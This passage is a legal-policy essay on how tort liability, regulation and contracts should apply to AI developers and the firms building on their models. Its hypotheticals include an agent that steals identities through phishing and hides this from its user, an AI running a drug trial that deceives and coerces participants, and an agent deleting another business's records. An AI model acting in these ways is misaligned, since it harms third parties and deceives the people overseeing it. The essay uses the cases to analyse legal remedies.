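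One drawback is that plaintiffs who can win without investigating a company may not investigate it. Negligence suits can reveal a company's internal decisions, which sometimes prompts regulators to act. Ramakrishnan expects plaintiffs to keep investigating because evidence of serious wrongdoing raises the damages. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleged that OpenAI had cut months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o to a week so that it could launch before Google's competing model. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan is probably right about cases as serious as that one, but in a case worth $50,000, a sensible lawyer would prove the malfunction and not investigate further.

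### Borrowing a standard from medicine

Someone still has to decide how careful a developer should have been. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) doubts that one standard of reasonable care can fit so many companies and uses while practices change so fast. People have tried for years to define "reasonable" software development, but there is little evidence that any one approach is safer. Medicine has similar disagreements, and courts have responded by holding doctors to "customary care". A doctor is liable only for departing from an established practice of the profession, and following a minority school of thought is enough to avoid liability.

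Choi thinks this standard may suit AI developers better. Experts would have to explain the industry's practices in court, and developers would still be liable for obviously unacceptable conduct. Treating developers as professionals might also help with the first of Ramakrishnan's gaps, because the rule against recovering purely financial loss does not apply to professional malpractice. But *Ultramares* also involved professionals, and the lender lost because it was not their client.

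A serious weakness of the comparison with medicine is that there are many doctors, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models. If all of these companies skip a test because it would delay a launch, skipping it becomes the custom. Under ordinary negligence law, a company that follows an inadequate industry standard can still be liable. Choi also wants experts to compile a list of the worst practices in AI development, which would help as long as the developers did not write it.

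### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, thinks reasonable care is too little to ask. In his example, an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He expects courts to treat developers the same way, checking whether a company used well-established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a model when so little is known about controlling it.

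The difference between negligence and strict liability matters because nobody knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. Under negligence law, a company that has adopted every established precaution gains little from inventing a better one. Under strict liability, it would save money whenever it found a cheap way to prevent harm. Courts would also not have to decide what careful AI development looks like.

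A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, SB 358, would apply strict liability in a fairly narrow set of cases. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities through phishing emails and hides this from the user. The developer would be liable if the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and if neither the user nor any firm that had adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. For torts that require a state of mind, the court would presume that the AI had the state of mind a jury would infer from similar human behaviour.

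Ordinary compensation cannot make a developer pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) therefore proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, whenever the harm could easily have been much worse.

In his example, an AI system running a drug trial struggles to recruit people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them. The drug harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000, for a total of $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million.

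That award is 200 times the compensation. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of more than about nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so even a statute might not allow it. Existing law also normally requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages. The amount would also depend heavily on a guess, since a jury that put the chance at 0.02% would award a tenth as much. Weil replies that regulators must estimate the same risks before they have seen the system fail. That is fair, but a regulator can order a precaution without putting a precise number on the danger.

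Weil's scheme also depends on small accidents happening before large ones. If only one in ten deployments as dangerous as the drug trial led to a lawsuit, developers would on average pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. Weil accepts that the scheme works badly if such early accidents are rare, and in an online discussion he conceded that developers might learn to prevent them without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. He would add compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it bought a policy or set aside enough money of its own.

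### Misuse, lost benefits and the decision to release

The programming tutor shows why Ramakrishnan rejects holding developers strictly liable for every misuse. A narrower rule could cover only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, but he doubts that courts could define its limits. The rule would presumably cover a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself. A model that finds flaws in complicated code is a less clear case, because defenders need that ability to repair their systems. Courts would have to weigh each capability's dangers against its uses, which they already do more openly under negligence law.

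Weil would make developers pay for harm and offset the lost benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes for useful AI. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision about a particular request. If someone asked for code with many honest uses and one criminal use, a developer with a large grant would still expect to lose money by providing it, so it would have its model refuse. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would change that, and it is hard to imagine a government running one.

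This answer is convincing when a user does the harm, but much less so against the Rhode Island bill, which applies when the user is innocent and the model has done something that nobody wanted. No useful service disappears if developers work harder to stop their models from stealing identities. Ramakrishnan accepts that his objection largely doesn't apply to strict liability for clear malfunctions. He prefers his own malfunction rule mainly because a developer that can prove it was careful would still have a chance of winning, which gives it a reason to be careful even when losing would bankrupt it.

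He also disputes the lesson drawn from SUVs. Courts tolerate unnecessary driving because society does, but they have been stricter with companies. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. By the same reasoning, releasing a model can be careless even if the developer took every known precaution. A developer that told a jury it could not have prevented its model's behaviour would be admitting it released something it could not control. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had tried this defence.

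Weil also objects that plaintiffs will struggle to prove that a missing precaution would have prevented their injury. Nobody knows what another month of testing would have found. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. The court awarded full damages without proof that a search would have saved him.

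Ramakrishnan and Weil are closer on clear malfunctions than their labels suggest. If courts adopted the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's rule, the two rules would give the victim of an identity-stealing agent different results only where the developer proved that it had taken reasonable care. In that case, the victim would lose under Ramakrishnan's rule and win under Weil's.

### Duties before anyone gets hurt

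In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. He has since changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A lawsuit after an epidemic would come too late, and the prospect of being sued can discourage developers from looking for risks. He therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks, with independent outsiders checking their work.

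The EU's AI Act already imposes duties of this kind. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of its training data. It must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from providing the technical documentation and the information for firms, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 also requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, including by attacking them as a malicious user would, to assess and reduce the systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the models against theft.

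These duties are broadly worded, so the EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 with more detail on transparency, copyright and safety. A developer can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies.

American states have taken a lighter approach. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California enacted one of them, SB 53, in 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The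 law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

SB 53 also makes developers report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Like Ramakrishnan's proposed duty, the law compares models with people. Its catastrophic risks include a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents. Neither law lets victims sue for a violation.

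In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act in 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's definition of a critical safety incident does not require actual harm, though state laws on frontier developers generally do. A regulator could therefore learn from near misses that would never produce a lawsuit. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that the draft could override those state laws but not generally applicable state laws, which presumably include negligence law.

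On 23 July the two representatives, with four cosponsors from both parties, introduced the part about frontier models separately as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that turning the draft into a bill took only seven weeks. As introduced, the bill would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The audits would partly provide the outside checking that Ramakrishnan wants.

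### How rules become part of reasonable care

Rules like these can help a victim even if she has no right to sue under them. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that American courts often treat a company's violation of a statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute is meant to prevent the kind of harm the company caused. Ignoring an industry safety standard also counts against a company. Following the rules helps its defence but usually does not guarantee a win.

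Suppose a developer promises in its SB 53 framework to test whether each new model can carry out cyberattacks, skips the test for one model, and that model then disables a hospital's computers. An injured patient could point to a standard the company set for itself. She could also compare the company's framework with those of its competitors, whose practices would otherwise be hard for an outsider to discover. The drawback is that a cautious lawyer will want the framework to promise as little as possible.

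Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators strengthen this link. A company could owe extra damages, and its directors could be personally liable, if it negligently caused a catastrophe after leaving out a precaution that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. Industry custom would then increase the liability of the least careful company. But developers might respond by keeping their best precautions secret, or by agreeing not to adopt expensive ones.

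### Trading audits for protection from lawsuits

Some legislators have proposed rewarding developers who accept outside checks. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. As first written, it gave the developer of a certified model a defence against suits over personal injury or property damage. The legislature did not pass it that year, and SB 53 contains no such defence.

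The case for this kind of safe harbour is that developers would volunteer for scrutiny that a legislature may be unable to impose. They would also know in advance what they had to do, which juries can't tell them. Private certifiers could update their tests faster than legislators can amend a statute. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, a group that promoted SB 813, made a similar argument in a statement endorsing the FRONTIER Act, published by Capitol Releases. He called for a competitive market of independent verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

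Competition between certifiers could easily go wrong. A developer that chooses and pays its certifier will be tempted to pick a lenient one, and many qualified people are former employees of the same few developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. It also says that liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, is what would give a developer's other duties consequences.

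A complete defence would also remove the incentive to do more than the certifier requires, which is one of the main reasons to keep negligence law alongside regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that a legislature may let compliance bar lawsuits, but urge caution. A better compromise would be to presume that a certified developer took reasonable care and let the victim prove otherwise. Ramakrishnan instead suggests making a developer that loses a lawsuit pay extra damages if it had not employed independent evaluators. That would encourage audits without taking away anyone's right to sue.

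### The wrong dose under a duty of care

Ramakrishnan cites answers about medicine doses as one example of useful output that strict liability would discourage. Under negligence, if someone uses a model's correct answer to harm themselves, the developer is liable only if letting the model answer so freely was unjustified.

The subscriber received a wrong figure and was physically injured, so she does not need a new duty of care. If the error came from the developer's training, the malfunction rule should get her to a jury, because people clearly expect a health app not to give a figure above the maximum printed on the packet. The developer could reply with evidence of its testing. If it had left out a cheap check against a drug database, it would probably lose. If it had done everything reasonable and the model still made a very rare mistake, she would get nothing from the developer, whereas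 strict liability would compensate her.

If the app firm's faulty dosage table caused the error, the firm was careless and the developer probably was not. Ramakrishnan reaches the same result for a university that badly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases, unless the developer had reason to suspect it would be careless. If the careless system prompt caused the error, the developer's liability would depend largely on whether it had warned the firm about the model's weakness with doses. In Europe, Article 53 requires developers to document a model's limitations, and an American plaintiff could use those documents to show what the developer knew.

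SB 53 would do little to help her, since a single overdose is far from a catastrophe. Professional standards might hurt her case, because a court applying customary care could find for the developer if no developer checked doses against a database. Under ordinary negligence, a jury could still decide that the whole industry had been careless. A certificate under the first version of SB 813 could have defeated her claim against the developer, even if the certifier had never asked the model about medicines.

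## Who along the supply chain can prevent harm most cheaply

Either company in the wrong-dose example could have added a check against a drug database, the developer for all its customers or the app firm for its own subscribers. Economists who study accident law would ask which company could have prevented the injury at lower cost.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The law professor Guido Calabresi developed this approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He thought accident law should minimize the sum of the harm accidents do and the money people spend avoiding them. One way to do this is to hold liable the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the least expense. That party will take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it prevents, and will otherwise pay for the harm, so a court does not have to decide which precautions are worthwhile.

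Assigning the duty to whoever can prevent harm most cheaply works well when one party has most of the control. An app firm can check its own dosage table for almost nothing, while the developer would have to inspect every customer's data. But if the model itself gets a dose wrong in every app, the developer can fix it once, whereas a hundred firms would each have to find a workaround.

Placing liability on the party that can prevent harm most cheaply is harder when two parties can each remove part of the risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's work to argue that, in such cases, any party not exposed to liability will invest too little in prevention. For example, if an AI agent's memory component causes an error, the person who approved the agent's last step may be liable while the component's designer is not.

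### A worked example

Suppose wrong doses from health apps built on one model cause $10 million of harm a year. The developer can spend $2 million a year on a filter that removes 60% of the harm. The app firms can spend a combined $1 million a year checking answers before displaying them, which halves whatever harm remains.

The filter alone leaves $4 million of harm and the checks alone leave $5 million, but the total cost, including the precaution, is $6 million either way. With both, the checks halve the $4 million of harm left by the filter to $2 million. Adding the $3 million spent on precautions gives a total of $5 million, so it is best if everyone acts.

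This example has no single cheapest avoider. The app firms' precaution is cheaper, the developer's is more effective, and the total cost is the same whichever of them acts alone. A judge who chose only one of them would waste $1 million a year.

We assume for now that the companies make no deals with each other, that they can all pay what they owe, and that courts know these figures. If the developer is immune and the app firms are strictly liable, the firms will run the checks, because spending $1 million saves them $5 million, but the developer has no reason to build the filter. If the developer alone is strictly liable, it will build the filter to save $6 million, and the firms will skip the checks.

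Under negligence, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. The filter is worth its $2 million cost even when the firms are already checking, because it reduces the remaining harm from $5 million to $2 million. The checks are worth their $1 million cost even when the filter is running, because they reduce the harm from $4 million to $2 million. Both sides therefore take their precautions to avoid liability. Since neither was careless, the injured subscribers bear the remaining $2 million in harm.

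Legislators could get both precautions and still compensate the subscribers by making the developer strictly liable but letting it recover money from careless app firms, much as the Carmack Amendment lets one railroad recover from another. The firms would run the checks to avoid reimbursing the developer, and the developer would build the filter and pay for the remaining harm.

| Rule | Who acts | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total | Who bears the remaining harm |
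|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer immune, app firms strictly liable | App firms | $1m | $5m | $6m | App firms |
| Developer alone strictly liable | Developer | $2m | $4m | $6m | Developer |
| Negligence for both | Both | $3m | $2m | $5m | Subscribers |
| Developer strictly liable, with a claim against careless app firms | Both | $3m | $2m | $5m | Developer |

Splitting the cost of all harm evenly between the developer and the app firms, however careful they had been, would not work as well. If the firms were already checking, the filter would prevent another $3 million of harm, but the developer would save only $1.5 million, so it would not spend $2 million on the filter. Colorado's fault-sharing law for discrimination avoids this problem as long as a careful company gets no share of the fault.

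The good result under negligence depends heavily on courts having the right figures. If a jury believed that the filter removed only 30% of the harm, it would conclude that the filter saved $1.5 million and was not worth building. Under strict liability, the developer makes that estimate, and it has the test results.

### When companies can bargain over safety

The companies can also make deals. If the app firms are liable, the filter saves them $3 million, so they should be willing to pay the developer more than the $2 million the filter costs. If the developer is liable, the checks save it $2 million, so it could pay the firms to run them. Either deal brings the total down to $5 million. The economist Ronald Coase argued more generally in 1960 that if bargaining is cheap enough, people will agree on the worthwhile precautions whoever the law makes liable. The law then mostly determines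 who pays for the remaining harm, and the companies can shift even that cost through their prices.

Two hundred app firms would struggle to negotiate together, and none would buy a $2 million filter on its own to save $15,000. But the developer could build the filter and charge each firm $12,000 more a year for access. It would collect $2.4 million a year, and every firm would still be better off.

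*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models a similar market in more detail. One developer sells access to several competing firms. It first chooses how much to spend on safety training and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms decide how much safety training to add and compete for customers. The model initially assumes that only the firms lose money from accidents. The developer still invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer model, but it may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit.

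Tsoy then moves part of the firms' existing liability to the developer. The developer charges a higher fee to make up for it, and everyone's profits and safety spending stay the same. In this model, unequal bargaining power is not always bad for safety, because a developer with more bargaining power keeps more of the value its investment creates for the firms and so invests more.

However, the model's finding that liability makes no difference depends on the strong assumption that the developer and each firm bargain over the firm's safety training as well as the fee. In practice, a developer may not be able to tell how carefully a firm checks its app.

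### What a developer's contract does

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that buy access to its models. They make the customer responsible for evaluating "whether Outputs are appropriate for Customer's use case", including whether a person should review the answers. The customer must also warn its users not to rely on factual claims without checking them.

Anthropic provides the service "as is" and does not promise accurate answers. Each side's liability to the other excludes lost profits and cannot exceed what the customer paid for the service over the past year. The cap covers negligence and strict product liability as far as the law allows. If the health-app firm had bought access on these terms for $40,000 a year and then paid the injured subscriber $500,000, it could recover at most $40,000 from the developer, even if the model's training had caused the error.

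The contract also includes indemnities, or promises to cover the other side when an outsider sues. Anthropic covers customers against claims that their authorised use of its models infringes intellectual property. Customers cover Anthropic against claims related to inputs they or their users provide, or to uses that break Anthropic's rules. The cap does not apply to these indemnities.

The developer would not indemnify the app firm for a wrong dose, and whether the firm would have to indemnify the developer is debatable. The subscriber's question and the firm's system prompt both count as inputs, but her complaint is about the answer. A claim that the firm wrote its prompt carelessly would fit the indemnity clause better than a claim about the model's training. The indemnity does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law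 or breach of the contract. These exceptions do not include ordinary carelessness, so a developer with the same clause might seek reimbursement for harm it carelessly caused, though courts often read such clauses narrowly.

A small firm usually has to accept terms like these or go without the model. This matters less if the firm understands the risk and pays a lower price because of it than if it overlooks the clause or signs knowing it would go bankrupt before paying a large claim.

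### When contracts cannot shift the loss

The subscriber never signed the developer's contract, so if the law lets her sue the developer, the indemnity affects only whether the app firm has to reimburse the developer afterward.

An indemnity is also worth little if the firm that gave it has no money, so a developer that subscribers can sue still has a reason to build the filter even if its customers have indemnified it. If the developer is immune and its customers could go bankrupt, nobody may have an incentive to prevent harm. Suppose the app firms could pay for only 15% of the harm they caused. The checks would cost them $1 million and save them only $750,000, so they would skip the checks, and the full $10 million of harm would occur.

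Hidden information can also prevent a worthwhile deal. An app firm cannot easily tell whether the developer's filter removes 60% of the harm or 6%, so it may refuse to pay extra for it. The developer, in turn, cannot easily tell how well the firm's own checks work. Anthropic's terms let it ask customers how they use its models, but do not give customers a similar right to see its safety tests. In Europe, Article 53 of the AI Act partly addresses this by requiring developers to tell customers about a model's limitations.

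Longer supply chains make this worse. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes research on the "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company can see little of the chain because it has no contract with the firms there. An app firm that bought access through an intermediary might not know what to ask the developer.

Reed and colleagues point out that no contract can make a company disclose a risk it does not know it has created. They would keep the business that uses an AI system primarily responsible to its regulator, but would also give developers and deployers duties according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This would help with risks that business cannot see, though regulators would have to judge those four factors in each case.

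### How a weak rule for deployers could backfire

A regulator could require safety measures without waiting for anyone to sue. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari argue in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) that regulating only the deployer can reduce safety. In their model, a developer brings a product to some level of safety and a deployer then makes it safer. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, and a safer product earns more. They agree on how to share the revenue before either invests. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer, the deployer or both.

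In the simplest case, each company's cost equals the square of the safety it adds, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5. If a regulator requires the deployer's product to reach at least 0.4, which it already does, the developer can stop investing, because the deployer still makes a small profit by reaching 0.4 alone. Safety then falls to 0.4, while the developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.2 because it no longer spends anything.

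Without the rule, this would have cost the developer too much revenue to be worthwhile, because the deployer would have added only 0.25 by itself. The rule makes the deployer make up the difference. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with these kinds of costs, some weak requirement will backfire however the companies split the revenue, as long as both get a share.

Regulating both companies can work much better. If the regulator requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the deployer to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third. Each company wanted the other to invest more, but neither could rely on the other's promise to do so. The regulation makes both promises credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for it.

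The model concerns minimum standards, not liability. It assumes that a regulator can measure safety and enforce the standard perfectly, and that customers pay more for safer products. But customers may not pay more to prevent harm to strangers.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring in a model with competing deployers, and attributes the difference mainly to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the deal probably matters too. Tsoy's developer negotiates its fee after investing, so skimping on safety would lower the fee, whereas Laufer and colleagues' developer secures its share before investing. Regulators should worry most about backfiring when developers sell access on long fixed contracts and customers cannot easily switch.

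### How jurors might divide the fault

In the worked example, we assumed that a careless company pays for all the harm its carelessness causes. On that assumption, a developer that left out the filter while the app firms ran their checks would owe $3 million for the harm the filter would have prevented. But in most American states, damages fall if the jury thinks the victim was partly at fault. If juries put a third of the fault on subscribers for not reading the packet, the developer would owe only $2 million. The filter also costs $2 million, so the developer would no longer save money by building it.

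The November 2026 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gives some idea of how people divide fault. The 199 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each judged two of four stories, in which someone lost $100,000:

- A fan cloned an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one of the fan's recordings to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped.
- A man with a kidney condition ignored an AI system's warning to see a doctor, followed its diet plan and also fasted on a friend's advice.
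- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later revealed parts of it to strangers.
- A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deleted another business's records.

Participants blamed the AI system most often when the company behind it had helped cause the harm. They assigned the system some fault in about 40% of judgments about the novel and 37% of those about the deleted records, compared with 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the diet.

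When participants had to leave the AI system out, they shifted some of its blame to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of cases, depending on the standard used for how the blame should be redistributed. The 73% figure assumes that the company should take on the AI system's whole share, and the 27% figure assumes that everyone's share should grow in proportion. For example, if a participant had given 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system, the company should end up with 55% under the first standard and about 47% under the second.

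The higher figure is fairer if the AI system is the company's product, because the company should then be responsible for all of the product's mistakes. The lower figure is better evidence that participants treated victims and users more harshly.

In the diet story, participants assigned an average of 64% of the fault to the man who ignored the warning. Many states would award him nothing because they bar claims by victims who bear more than half of the fault. The subscriber who took the wrong dose should have a stronger claim. She was injured by following the app's answer, whereas the man's doctor said that the AI system's diet plan was safe, and medical tests showed that the fasting had injured him.

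Finally, the researchers explained how the percentages would affect what each party paid. Some participants learned about rules with a sharp threshold, such as one that makes a company liable for all of the victim's damages if it bears at least 51% of the fault. They changed their answers enough to cross a threshold in only 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that had not learned about these rules. One participant raised a company's share from 10% to exactly 51% and justified it by assuming that the company had promised to keep the novel safe, which was not in the story.

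This result is mildly reassuring for legislators who want to make careless AI companies jointly and severally liable, because jurors might otherwise invent fault to make the richest party pay. But the researchers did not tell participants who could afford to pay, and real jurors may guess that an AI company can.

### When someone changes the model

A deployer or user can also alter the model, which changes who can prevent harm most cheaply. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as joint work, in which the developer supplies the model and the computers while the deployer supplies its data and expertise. A developer that hosts the fine-tuning can scan the data for signs of an attempt to remove the model's safeguards, and can test the altered model before anyone uses it. But the developer is much less likely to notice a wrong figure in a dosage table, which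 the deployer could easily check.

A developer has far fewer ways to prevent harm once others have downloaded its model's weights. It could publish its filter with the weights, but the filter is separate software that a deployer can leave out. If ten firms each had to build their own filter for $2 million, they would spend $20 million to prevent less than $10 million of harm. The developer's most useful precautions come earlier, when it tests the model and decides whether to release it. Tsoy's model suggests that firms using an open model would generally end up with less safety training overall, because they would not benefit from a hosted developer's continuing investment.

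Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, would assign responsibility according to how specific each party's intentions were and how well it could foresee the harm. Hilbert thinks that when someone downstream removes a model's safeguards, the developer's liability should fall and the deployer's or user's should rise.

This seems right when someone secretly defeats the controls on a hosted model. It is less clear for open weights, because Hilbert's two tests lead to different conclusions. The person who removed the safeguards had the more specific intention, but the developer could easily foresee that somebody would remove them. Whoever removes them may also be anonymous or have no money. There is therefore a good case for keeping the developer liable if the model was so dangerous that releasing it was careless. The component-parts rule would protect the developer if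 the model was sound when released.

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's AI system or model can take on a provider's duties. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, as *Law at the Speed of AI* notes. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to European Commission guidelines from July 2025. Its duties then cover only the modification, so it would document its own changes and new training data, not the whole model.

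The threshold gives small firms certainty that ordinary fine-tuning won't make them providers, since it uses far less than a third of the original computing power. But computing power is a poor measure of danger. Someone can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that amount without becoming a provider. The health-app firm could also introduce its faulty dosage table while staying far below the threshold.

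The subscriber could still seek compensation from the firm, because the threshold determines only who has a provider's duties under the AI Act. Under the Product Liability Directive, a company's responsibility for a modified product depends on how the change affects the product, not on how much computing power the change took.

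## What liability does to safety and to supply

A supplier that becomes liable for its customers' products may make its own product safer, raise its price, or stop selling. In the early 1990s several American plastics makers stopped supplying medical implant makers, and economists have since measured some of the effects.

### Plastics suppliers and medical implants

Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of a polymer from DuPont. Surgeons noticed in the late 1980s that the joints were breaking up and that patients were losing bone, and in June 1990 Vitek filed for bankruptcy, facing many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, which could still pay. DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from jaw implants. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

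DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and other suppliers also left the market. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had caused most of the lawsuits. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. The fall was much smaller among foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. The polymer makers' own patenting did not fall.

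Their model shows why a supplier might leave instead of charging more. Suppose a unit of material costs nothing to produce, and the most that device makers will pay for it is spread evenly between nothing and $1. A supplier without competitors would charge 50 cents and sell to half of them. If each sale also brought an expected legal cost of 40 cents, the best price would be 70 cents, and only 30% would buy. Once the legal cost passed $1, no price would be profitable. The real suppliers also had little revenue to lose by leaving, because implants brought in a tiny fraction of what they earned from other industries.

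The component-parts rule already protected DuPont, but the company had to spend ten years proving that in court. In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which lets a supplier ask for early dismissal if it did not help to design, test or make the implant and its material was not defective. Implant patenting caught up with patenting for other devices within four or five years. Galasso and Luo treat this recovery as only suggestive evidence of the Act's effect, since device makers had also found new suppliers and offered the old ones stronger indemnities.

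Fewer patents do not necessarily leave patients worse off, because some of the missing implants might have been as bad as Vitek's. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices would have been worth at least $4.1 billion a year, but this figure does not fully count the injuries they might have caused.

Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same thing could happen, because large suppliers sell a general-purpose input to many small firms that might go bankrupt. A developer that had to pay for every health app's mistakes might ban health apps. But DuPont could have done little to make jaw joints safer, whereas a developer can train its model to give better answers about doses. Health care is probably also a much larger share of a developer's business than implants were of DuPont's.

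An AI version of the 1998 Act would let the developer be dismissed early from the wrong-dose case if the app firm's faulty dosage table caused the error, but not if the model's training did.

### Lawsuits against the manufacturer

Liability seems to do less damage to innovation when it falls on the company that designed the product. Galasso and Luo describe a 1993 study in which the economists Viscusi and Moore compared large American manufacturers' liability insurance costs with their research spending in the 1980s. Firms with higher liability costs generally did more research. At average liability costs, the estimated effect was a 15% increase in research spending relative to sales, but at very high costs the effect was negative. The study could not fully establish that liability costs caused the extra research, since a company with risky new products may spend heavily on research and insurance.

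In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Mass litigation lasted about seven years on average, and during it defendants were about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new product of the same type as the one in litigation. Their applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and did not slow down in other product categories. Devices introduced during and after the litigation also tended to be safer than earlier ones.

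These results suggest that making developers liable for their own models' flaws would reduce supply less than making them liable for customers' mistakes. The comparison is loose, though. A device company can delay one product while selling the others, but a developer sells the same model for almost every use, so it would be more likely to make the model refuse certain subjects than to delay the whole release. AI also changes a great deal in seven years.

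### Old aircraft and their pilots

Reducing a manufacturer's liability can make users more careful. By the early 1990s, American makers of small aircraft could face lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred product liability claims against manufacturers over planes with fewer than 20 seats once the planes were 18 years old.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this age limit to isolate the response of owners and pilots, since manufacturers could not redesign old planes. They tracked accidents in a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003, controlling for each plane's age and model. The chance of an accident fell by about 11% when a plane lost its liability cover. The figure was nearly the same for planes that turned 18 after the law passed. When they repeated the analysis as if Congress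 had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared. The final version of the study reported a fall of about 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

Owners retired more of their old planes, and pilots flew much less at night. Pilots also seem to have worn seat belts and filed flight plans more often, though that evidence comes only from planes that had accidents. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 also suggested a fall in accidents but was too imprecise to rule out chance. Part of the gain in safety came from people flying less, so they also lost some of the benefits of flying.

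Liability can also affect safety through the supply of new planes. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, concluded that this reduced sales of new small aircraft by 90% and left an older fleet with an accident rate 25% to 35% higher. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Fuel prices and a recession also hurt sales in those years, so liability probably does not explain the whole fall.

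The 1994 law is most relevant to model weights that a developer released years ago and can no longer change. A developer that hosts a model can update or withdraw it, so there is less reason to end its liability after a fixed time. Pilots were also experts who risked their own lives. The app firm is in a somewhat similar position because it can check its product, and it would have more reason to do so if it could not pass the cost to the developer. The subscriber has little control over the answer she gets, and a criminal who uses a model against other people may be in no danger.

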